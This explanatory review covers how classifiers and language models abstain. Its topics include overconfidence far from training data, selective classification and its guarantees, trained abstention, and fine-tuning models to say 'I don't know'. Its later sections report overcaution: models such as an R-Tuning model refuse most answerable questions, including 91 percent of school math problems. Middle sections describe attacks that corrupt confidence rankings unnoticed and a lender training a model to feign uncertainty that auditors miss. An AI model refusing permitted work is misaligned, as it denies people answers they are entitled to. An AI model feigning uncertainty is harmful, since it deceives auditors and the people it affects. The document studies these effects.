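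A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a simple linear function in each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that extends forever and never leaves it. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the class with the largest slope moves further and further ahead of the others. If there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5 times the scaling factor, the network's confidence is 62 percent at a factor of 1, 99.3 percent at 10 and 99.995 percent at 20. This can be proved as long as no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

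Temperature scaling can't prevent this. Dividing the scores by 2 only means the input has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence. A confidence threshold doesn't help either, because these inputs pass it.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, but Hein and colleagues found that the same method often works on them. They scaled up images of random noise until each classifier was 99.9 percent confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The scaling factor was typically 8 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. On each of the four datasets they tried, the classifier was still more than 95 percent confident about more than 98 percent of the resulting images.

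### How both results can hold

Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs that are scaled up, while the images in Kang and colleagues' experiments change mainly in content. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying the input by 100 also multiplies the output by 100. Suppose such a network responds to only one direction, and a familiar input in that direction gives a score of 10. An input of the same size 80 degrees away gives a score of about 1.7, which is closer to the default of 0. Making that input 100 times larger raises its score to about 170. Kang and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it limits the size of the inputs.

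Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that both results are correct, each in its own setting. They expect networks to approach a constant when the inputs have many dimensions and something in the network limits its signals or outputs, such as a softmax or normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. They expect outputs to grow indefinitely in networks that predict a number from a few inputs and have no such limits. But a softmax can't explain the difference from Hein and colleagues' result, because the classifiers in that result also use one. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but still lets one of them approach 1.

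Normalization offers more protection against very large inputs. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies the outputs of infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. It proves that a single layer norm, a common type of normalization, keeps this average within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets produce averages that grow without limit. A limited output is not necessarily cautious, though, since a classifier's confidence could level off at 99 percent. Kang and colleagues also found similar trends with and without normalization, so the drift does not depend on it.

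Both effects appear in Hein and colleagues' measurements. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence averaged 0.949 on familiar photos, 0.800 on photos of house numbers and 0.738 on photos of classrooms. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the default of 0.1. It was higher on random noise, at 0.825, than on the house numbers or classrooms, even though noise looks less like a photo. A network's average confidence can therefore move toward the default while the network still gives confident wrong answers on many images.

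### Training the default directly

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to give every class the same probability on noise images instead of relying on the drift. This builds in caution, but a threshold must still turn the low confidence into abstention. One version, CEDA, uses the noise images as they are. The other, ACET, first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, then trains the network to have low confidence on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

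| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos of other classes) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-10 photos altered to fool the classifier | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

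Both methods made the classifier unsure about noise and about house numbers, which it had not seen in training. Neither made it overcautious on familiar photos, where its confidence and accuracy barely changed. But neither made a difference on CIFAR-100 or the classroom images, which were also unfamiliar but look more like the training photos.

CEDA was also easy to exploit, since altering the noise raised its confidence from 0.100 to 0.985. ACET resisted this attack because its training included a weaker version of it. ACET also gave some protection against altered photos, which were not part of its training. The theorem still applied to ACET, however, and its classifiers became almost certain when the inputs were large enough.

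Changing a network's design can prevent overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score outgrows the others on such inputs. As an input to a ReLU network is scaled up, this class eventually scores highest, so the network defaults to "none of these" where an ordinary one would become certain.

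### Newer and larger models

More recent studies test the drift only indirectly, and their results are mixed. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined 44 ImageNet classifiers, including large transformers, and measured the strength of the signal entering the last layer in a range of them. Noise and other very simple images often produced weak signals, as Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts. But natural photos of objects outside ImageNet's classes often produced stronger signals than familiar photos did, so an unfamiliar photo can't be expected to produce a weak signal. This does not refute the explanation, because Kang and colleagues measured signals after multiplication by the weights, and a strong signal can still point in a direction that the weights ignore.

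For each model, Müller and Hein also set a confidence threshold that 95 percent of familiar images passed. On average, 53 percent of unfamiliar images passed it too, because the model's output did not move far enough toward the default to set them apart. The share ranged from 27 percent for a large transformer with extensive pretraining to 72 percent for a much smaller convolutional network.

The training method affects how well a network tells unfamiliar images from familiar ones, even when the network's design stays the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of one convolutional network, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. More accurate versions tended to be better at making this distinction, up to the original version's accuracy of about 76 percent. Above that level, more accurate versions tended to be slightly worse at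 it. Some of the methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of the highest class scores, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

Some models for tables of data also have a fixed default. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, pretrained models of this kind give the same prediction for every extremely unfamiliar query, so they are no more accurate on those queries than a constant guess. The proof does not guarantee that this prediction is cautious. Rocha and colleagues warn that a plausible constant can be more dangerous than a wildly wrong output because it arouses less suspicion. For example, if a network that estimates age from photos falls back on the average age in its training data, the result looks like any other estimate.

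## Classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low

Kang and colleagues' reward predictor abstains by default on unfamiliar images, without a threshold. Most systems that can abstain use a simpler design called selective prediction, in which an ordinary classifier gives each answer a confidence score and the system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. The usual score is the softmax response, the probability that the classifier gives its top class. This explicit uncertainty estimate is crude because it mixes epistemic uncertainty with irreducible noise.

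### Risk and coverage

For example, a classifier might name the animal in ten photos with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55, where the answers scored 0.91, 0.70 and 0.55 are wrong. The threshold determines how many answers the system gives and how many of those are wrong. The last column shows what the selective risk would be if the scores had ranked all seven right answers above the three wrong ones.

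| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | With a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Risk usually rises with coverage, but one confident mistake can cause a bump in the curve, as the answer scored 0.91 does here. Researchers often summarize the curve by its average selective risk over all coverages, which is about 15 percent in this example, compared with 6 percent for a perfect ranking.

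The curve depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were 0.2 lower, moving each threshold down by 0.2 would give the same table. Calibration matters when someone fixes the threshold in advance, for example at the 0.8 that Chow's rule gives for payoffs of +1 and −4. A classifier can therefore do well on either calibration or ranking and badly on the other.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

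A developer may know what error rate is acceptable but not which confidence threshold achieves it. A threshold that just meets the target on a batch of test images may do worse on new images, because the batch may contain few errors by luck. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) allow for this luck by using a calibration set of labeled images that the network did not train on. The developer chooses a target error rate and a small allowed probability δ of exceeding it.

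For each threshold it tries, the method counts the calibration images that pass, n, and the errors among them, k. It then finds the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

P(at most k errors in n answers, if the true error rate is b) = δ′

If b is below the target, the method tries a lower threshold to raise coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the range left to search, so a calibration set of 5,000 images takes 13 steps. Setting δ′ to δ/13 keeps the total chance of failure at or below δ. If the classifier answers n calibration images with no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. With δ at 0.001, it must answer about 940 images without an error before the method can guarantee an error rate of at most 1 percent.

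On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1 percent, the system answered 79 percent of new test photos and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. On ImageNet, with a target of 2 percent, it answered 59 percent of images when an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses. When only the top guess counted, it answered 26 percent. That was far too cautious, since the network's top guess would have been right for more than 60 percent of the images the system declined.

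The test error stayed below the target in every run that Geifman and El-Yaniv report, but their printed guarantees look too tight. In the CIFAR-10 run, the network made about 31 errors on the 3,900 calibration photos that passed the confidence threshold. Their formula gives a bound of about 1.5 percent, not the reported 0.99 percent. For the ImageNet run with five guesses, which used a calibration set five times as large, the formula gives about 2.3 percent instead of 2 percent.

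The method works with any confidence score, but an unreliable score reduces coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Monte Carlo dropout matched the softmax response on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet at 60 percent coverage its error rate was over 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for the softmax response.

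The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a classifier errs on 1 percent of the clear photos that pass its threshold and on 20 percent of the foggy ones. If 1 percent of the passing photos in the calibration set are foggy, the selective risk is about 1.2 percent. If the weather changes and 30 percent of the passing photos are foggy, the risk rises to 6.7 percent with the same threshold. The calculation used labels from clear weather, so it doesn't account for the change. To restore the guarantee, someone would have to label a new calibration set that includes the fog.

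### Training the classifier to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built the reject option into the network in *SelectiveNet*. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students may choose five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network that will classify only 80 percent of images could concentrate on learning those.

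SelectiveNet has one main body and three outputs, or "heads". The prediction head names a class, and the selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5 or lower, the network abstains. Training minimizes

(average of g · loss) / (average of g) + λ · max(0, c − average of g)²

where the loss measures how wrong the prediction is and c is the target coverage. The network can reduce the first term by lowering g on images it tends to get wrong. The second term stops it from abstaining on nearly everything. With λ at 32, as in the experiments, an average g of 0.7 against a target of 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.32.

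An image with g near 0 has almost no effect on the prediction head, so the network could start rejecting difficult images before it learns useful features. The third head prevents this by learning to classify every training image, which forces the shared body to learn from all of them. This head has no role after training.

The selective risk on CIFAR-10 was lower than with a softmax threshold on a standard network of the same kind:

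| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% |

On photos of cats and dogs at 80 percent coverage, SelectiveNet roughly halved the error rate, from 0.68 to 0.35 percent. On photos of house numbers, the two methods tied at 95 percent coverage, and SelectiveNet was slightly better at lower coverages.

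SelectiveNet still needed a threshold to reach its intended coverage. A network trained for 70 percent coverage classified 77 percent of the test images. A softmax threshold chosen on the training images was further off, at 60 percent. For the comparison above, Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore adjusted the thresholds on a separate set of images, which needed no labels. After this adjustment, g works like any other confidence score, so the built-in reject option becomes partly an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

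The exam analogy explains less of the gain than it seems to. A network trained for 90 percent coverage and then adjusted to 80 percent erred on 0.79 percent of its answers, no worse than the 0.86 percent of the network trained for 80 percent. If specializing in one coverage were important, the adjusted network should have done clearly worse. Specializing did seem to help at 70 percent coverage, where the network trained for 90 percent erred on 0.51 percent of its answers and the network trained for 70 percent erred on 0.32 percent.

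Later experiments found that trained rejection helps because it produces a better classifier, not a better rejection rule. Researchers took networks trained this way and ranked the images by the networks' ordinary class scores instead of their trained rejection scores. This lowered the selective risk further at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, without any extra computation. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models.

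Training with a reject option can therefore help even a developer who then abstains using an ordinary confidence threshold. The lower error rates in the table are real, but they don't show that the selection head is better at detecting the network's mistakes.

### Confidence on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the standard early comparison of uncertainty estimates on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also tested text classifiers on unfamiliar topics, and an ad-click prediction model on inputs with some categories replaced at random.

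Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling, which was fitted on familiar data, worked well on such data and under slight distortion, but its calibration error rose sharply under stronger distortion. On the advertising data, its probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones.

Ensembles were the most robust method overall. On the distorted images they had the highest accuracy and, under stronger shifts, the lowest calibration error. Ovadia and colleagues mostly used ensembles of ten networks, though five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not have the same effect, so the gain does not come just from having more parameters. On handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did better than ensembles under strong shifts, though it was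 hard to train on larger tasks. On the advertising data, dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once more than 60 percent of the categories were random.

A poorly calibrated system can still abstain on the right inputs. If fog lowered a classifier's accuracy but left it more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a higher confidence threshold could restore the old error rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examine this ranking directly by measuring the gap between a classifier's selective accuracy and that of a perfect ranking with the same overall accuracy. If a classifier gets 70 percent of all images right, a perfect ranking would make no errors up to 70 percent coverage, and its accuracy would be 0.7/c at any higher coverage c.

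The gap to the perfect ranking grew as the distortion of CIFAR-10 images got stronger, and also when a cancer detector trained on tissue images from some hospitals processed images from another. The perfect ranking already accounts for the drop in accuracy, so a wider gap means that the classifiers also got worse at identifying their mistakes. A developer who raises the threshold would have to give up more coverage than the lower accuracy alone would require.

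Part of the gap comes from irreducible noise, which no score can remove. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest to limited network capacity, poor confidence ranking, small samples, imperfect training and distribution shift. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain images during training and teaches the network to abstain as well as classify, helped slightly. An ensemble of five networks helped most. That comparison used images similar to the training data, but together with Ovadia and colleagues' results it makes ensembles the best-supported choice, though they take several times the computation of a single network. A variant in Rabanser's thesis needs less computation because it combines predictions from versions of one network saved at different points in its training.

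Temperature scaling can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because softmax confidence depends on the overall size of the class scores. Suppose one image's top class is 1 point ahead of a single rival, with all other classes far behind, and a second image's top class is 2 points ahead of each of three rivals. Softmax confidence is 73 percent for the first image and 71 percent for the second. If all the scores double, the confidences become 88 and 95 percent, and the order reverses. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* identifies this sensitivity as a weakness of softmax-based scores and proposes using margins between the raw class scores instead. The second image has the larger margin at any scale.

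### Attacks that leave the answers unchanged

An attacker can also deliberately look for inputs that make the confidence ranking fail. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) demonstrates an attack that makes tiny changes to images so that right answers lose confidence and wrong ones gain it. The attack rejects any change that would alter the classifier's answer, so accuracy stays the same and an operator who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing.

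In one test on ImageNet, the attacker could see a classifier's answers but not its internal workings, and could change each color value by at most 0.5 percent of its range. The classifier's average selective risk rose from 7.0 to 43.7 percent, while its accuracy stayed at 76.0 percent. The average selective risk of an ensemble of five such networks rose less, from 6.4 to 18.2 percent, or to 27.9 percent when the attacker had prepared the changes on networks of the same design. Training a single network on ordinary adversarial images, which aim to change the answer, did not protect it much.

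Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, this time with full knowledge of the network. On CIFAR-10, one version answered 78 percent of the images and got 0.67 percent of those wrong. Under attack, it answered the same share of images, but its error rate on them rose to 8.3 percent. That is the highest rate possible when answering 78 percent, because the network misclassifies 6.5 percent of all images and it answered essentially all of those. Abstaining at random would have given a lower error rate, about 6.5 percent. The attack worked just as well on a second version with a different main body.

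Attacking the class scores did slightly more damage to SelectiveNet than attacking the selection head, even though the selection head decides when to abstain. A separate head therefore gives little protection when it shares a body with the classifier. These tests show that training a network to abstain doesn't make it safe from this kind of attack, but they don't show whether SelectiveNet is more vulnerable than the ensembles above, because they used a different dataset and a better-informed attacker.

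Someone attacking many images in this way must know or guess which answers are right, which limits large-scale sabotage. A single loan applicant doesn't need this knowledge, because it is enough to raise the classifier's confidence in one favorable answer.

### Institutions that create false uncertainty

An institution can also abuse abstention by training its own model to show false uncertainty. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (*Confidential Guardian*, 2025) describe a lender that does this to send unwanted applicants to a slow, demanding review. Many will abandon it, so regulators see few outright refusals. The model still assigns slightly more confidence to the right answer than to the others, so auditors who check its accuracy find nothing wrong.

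In one experiment on loan data, the targeted group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. They made up about 2 percent of all applicants. The manipulation lowered the model's confidence in its repayment predictions for this group but left their accuracy almost unchanged. The predictions were still more accurate for this group (93.7 percent) than overall (91.8 percent).

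Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that checks calibration instead of accuracy. An auditor runs the model on a reference set of people with known outcomes, groups the predictions by confidence, and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. False uncertainty shows up as answers that are correct much more often than their confidence suggests. The auditor checks each confidence level separately because a small group of people hardly affects the overall average. On the loan data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap was 11.4 points at the confidence level the lender had targeted.

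A lender might cheat by reporting invented confidence scores or running a different model for the auditor. The proposed audit uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to one model, then proves that the scores came from that model and that every gap is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

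These proofs are practical for small models but slow for large ones. For the loan model, each record in the reference set took about 0.4 seconds on a laptop and required 2.8 megabytes of communication. For a network that estimates age from photos of faces, each photo would take an estimated 333 seconds and require 1.27 gigabytes, so a reference set of 1,000 photos would take almost four days.

The audit can miss false uncertainty if the reference set contains too few people from the targeted group. Milder manipulation is also harder to detect, but it is less useful to the lender because it separates the group less cleanly from everyone else. A failed audit justifies investigation but doesn't prove discrimination, because models that haven't been manipulated can also be badly calibrated. The direction of the error can help identify the cause, since distribution shift tends to make models overconfident,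 while this manipulation makes them underconfident.

A trained reject option would be no safer from such a lender, who controls the training and could train the selection head to abstain on the group directly. It could also be harder to audit. An auditor can check a confidence of 60 percent against outcomes, but SelectiveNet's g is not a probability of being right. The auditor would have to obtain the withheld predictions and compare their accuracy across groups of people. Rabanser and colleagues tested their audit only on classifiers that abstain based on a softmax threshold.

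## Language models trained to say they do not know

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know" instead of answering. Developers usually teach this during fine-tuning, the shorter second stage of training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant. The model then abstains without a threshold or a separate confidence score, so its caution is built in. Without such training, a model tends to hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer, when a question goes beyond what it has learned.

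### Why models guess

Some false answers originate in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Many facts follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorized someone's birthday can't work it out from other people's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the resulting errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should give false answers about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

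Fine-tuning could teach the model to abstain on those questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four right and scores 64, but gives 36 false answers. Abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

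They propose stating a confidence target t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which writes Chow's rule into the instructions. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Even a target of 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, would leave the first model at 60 and reduce the second to 28.

Two studies have reproduced the effect of such scoring on training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions. When a wrong answer and an abstention earned the same reward, abstention fell almost to zero in both studies. Kalai and colleagues also claim that benchmark scores lead developers to train models this way, but these experiments don't test that claim.

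### How fine-tuning sets the default

A model can learn defaults other than guessing. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, whereas an image classifier's default reflects its whole training set. If the pretrained model already knows a fact, fine-tuning can strengthen the link between the question and its answer. If the model doesn't know the fact, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this answer a "blind guess" because it is the same for every unfamiliar question.

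They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The first test used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent. In one training set, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

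On the second set's unfamiliar questions, a blind guess that assigns 25 percent probability to each letter has an average loss of 1.39, while one that assigns 50 percent each to B and C has a loss of only 0.69. Training should therefore favor the second guess. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread across the four letters, while the second model's moved toward half B and half C, as expected.

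The second test used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues had the pretrained model answer each question 12 times and called the question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then compared models trained on three versions of the data. The model trained with the correct answer on every example gave more false answers as test questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples abstained more instead. The third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, and its behavior did not depend on how familiar a question was, so the effect depended on which examples had the label.

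Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four answer choices earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model that earned −3 for abstaining guessed, while the model that earned 0 abstained. The first version is equivalent to scoring only accuracy, since a wrong answer and an abstention earn the same.

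In all these tests, the questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions. The unfamiliar ones had a familiar format but asked about facts the model did not know. Kang and colleagues therefore did not test whether a model would abstain sensibly on a new kind of task, which is where later studies found the most problems.

### Measuring what a model knows

Someone must find out which questions the model can't answer before labeling training examples "I don't know." The 12 attempts per question in the TriviaQA test are an explicit uncertainty estimate, made once for labeling and then discarded. The finished model's caution is built in, but it depends on how accurate that estimate was.

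*R-Tuning*, an earlier method, uses a simpler estimate. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if its original answer was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A second version measures the entropy of ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as unsure. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two and 2.3 if all ten differ.

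Whether a question is labeled known or unknown can depend on how the model's accuracy is estimated. Suppose a model gets a question right 40 percent of the time. The question has a 60 percent chance of being labeled unknown if the label is based on a single attempt, and about a 67 percent chance if the label requires more than six errors in 12 attempts. Wei and colleagues instead labeled a question unknown only if all 256 attempts failed. Under that rule, a question the model gets right once in 50 attempts would almost always count as known, and the model would learn to answer it.

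Reinforcement learning can avoid this labeling step. Kang and colleagues used the same rewards for every question, so the model could learn from its own successes and failures when to abstain. They still needed the right answers to score its responses. Abstaining can be rewarded only if the model sometimes does it at the start, so they first fine-tuned the model to write "I don't know" 40 percent of the time.

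### A default that recognition switches off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a default of this kind works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They followed "features", which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. They then strengthened or suppressed some of these features to see how the model's answer changed.

One group of features, active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, leads the model to reply that it can't answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that represent known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognize, the default features stay active and the model declines to name a sport. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for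 Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The same switch can fail without any interference. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline. The model declined without any suppression when asked about a less famous researcher. The default of declining depends on whether the model recognizes the subject, which is only a proxy for knowing the answer. The model is therefore more likely to answer an obscure question about a famous person than one about a stranger.

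The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer questions about Michael Jordan. Experiments on other models still support the general picture. Those models had internal signals for known and unknown names before they were trained as assistants, and changing these signals made the finished assistants refuse or invent answers. Fine-tuning may therefore connect "I don't know" to signals of familiarity that pretraining has already produced. This could explain why the labels in the TriviaQA experiment worked only when they matched what the model did not know.

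### Abstaining too often

A model that learns to abstain usually also abstains on questions it would have answered correctly. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that training on "I don't know" labels reduced the share of right answers by more than a third on two question sets, from 45 to 29 percent on TriviaQA and from 25 to 16 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

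Zhu and colleagues trace the excess caution to two problems with the labels. Questions that look nearly the same to the model can get opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. The labels also go out of date during training. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions it already answered well, its probability of the right answer rose on 69 percent of the questions where it had been below one half. Labels made before training would still have trained the model to abstain on many of them. Their method, CRaFT, reduces the excess caution by leaving out questions on which the model improves in such a trial run and by considering how certain the model's answers are.

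The losses can be much larger on new kinds of questions. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and others, including biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Training | Natural Questions | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
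| None, only an instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0.0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

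On ARC-Challenge, R-Tuning lost more than four right answers for every error it avoided. Wei and colleagues saw the same failure after training on a different set of factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the R-Tuning model abstained 91 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0 to 2.4 percent. It is more likely that the model had learned to treat an unfamiliar kind of question as one it couldn't answer than that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic, since other forms of abstention training left its accuracy intact.

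These results seem to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that learning to refuse is a skill that carries over to new tasks. But they judged R-Tuning by its accuracy on the questions it answered and by how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Neither measure penalizes a model for being unsure too often. Their main version also kept the answer and added "I am unsure", so a user would still see the answer, whereas the version that Wei and colleagues tested replaces it with "I don't know".

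The ability to abstain when appropriate may transfer better to new datasets in larger models. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal signals, to decide whether to answer or abstain. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on one dataset wrongly abstained on 91 and 70 percent of the answerable questions in two others. Another probe abstained on only 8 percent of the unanswerable questions in a new dataset, but that share rose to 85 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model.

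Language models sometimes abstain on questions they could answer correctly just because abstaining is an option. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer. The original version of one small model chose this option on 7 percent of ARC-Challenge questions, but a version trained on preferences between answers chose it on 86.5 percent, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, abstained on 69.4 percent of answerable logic problems when "Unknown" was an option. Its accuracy was 61.9 percent without that option.

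The logic result is weaker evidence of over-caution than it first appears. If the problems are true-or-false, random guessing would get half of them right, so a model with 61.9 percent accuracy could reasonably be unsure of many answers. With payoffs of +1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, such a model should abstain on every problem unless it can tell which ones it has solved. The preference-trained model is a clearer case of over-caution because it stopped giving many answers that it had been getting right.

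Some of the extra caution is useful. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the version of a model that refused factual questions most often also identified many more questions about invented things. The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that teaching a model to refuse harmful requests and then to admit ignorance substantially reduced its general ability and how often it answered correctly, while the reverse order did not.

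### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

With reinforcement learning, a developer can set how cautious a model should be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer only if its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent if λ is 1 and about 99 percent if λ is 100.

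Wei and colleagues kept the penalty at −1 and varied the reward for abstaining. Raising this reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstentions from 15 to 24 percent and removed mostly errors. Wrong answers fell from 27 to 19 percent, and right answers only from 58 to 57 percent. Raising it to 0.5 increased abstentions to 34 percent but removed more right answers than wrong ones. Right answers fell to about 51 percent, and wrong answers to 16 percent.

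With a reward of 0 for abstaining, TruthRL also transferred well to GSM8K, where its accuracy was 84.6 percent, slightly above the untrained model's, and it abstained on only 2.7 percent of the problems. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while some of the other methods gave false answers nearly every time. When the question suggested possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?", TruthRL answered 16.5 percent wrongly, compared with 19.4 percent on the full test set. On the same kind of question, R-Tuning's wrong answers rose from 33 to 44 percent.

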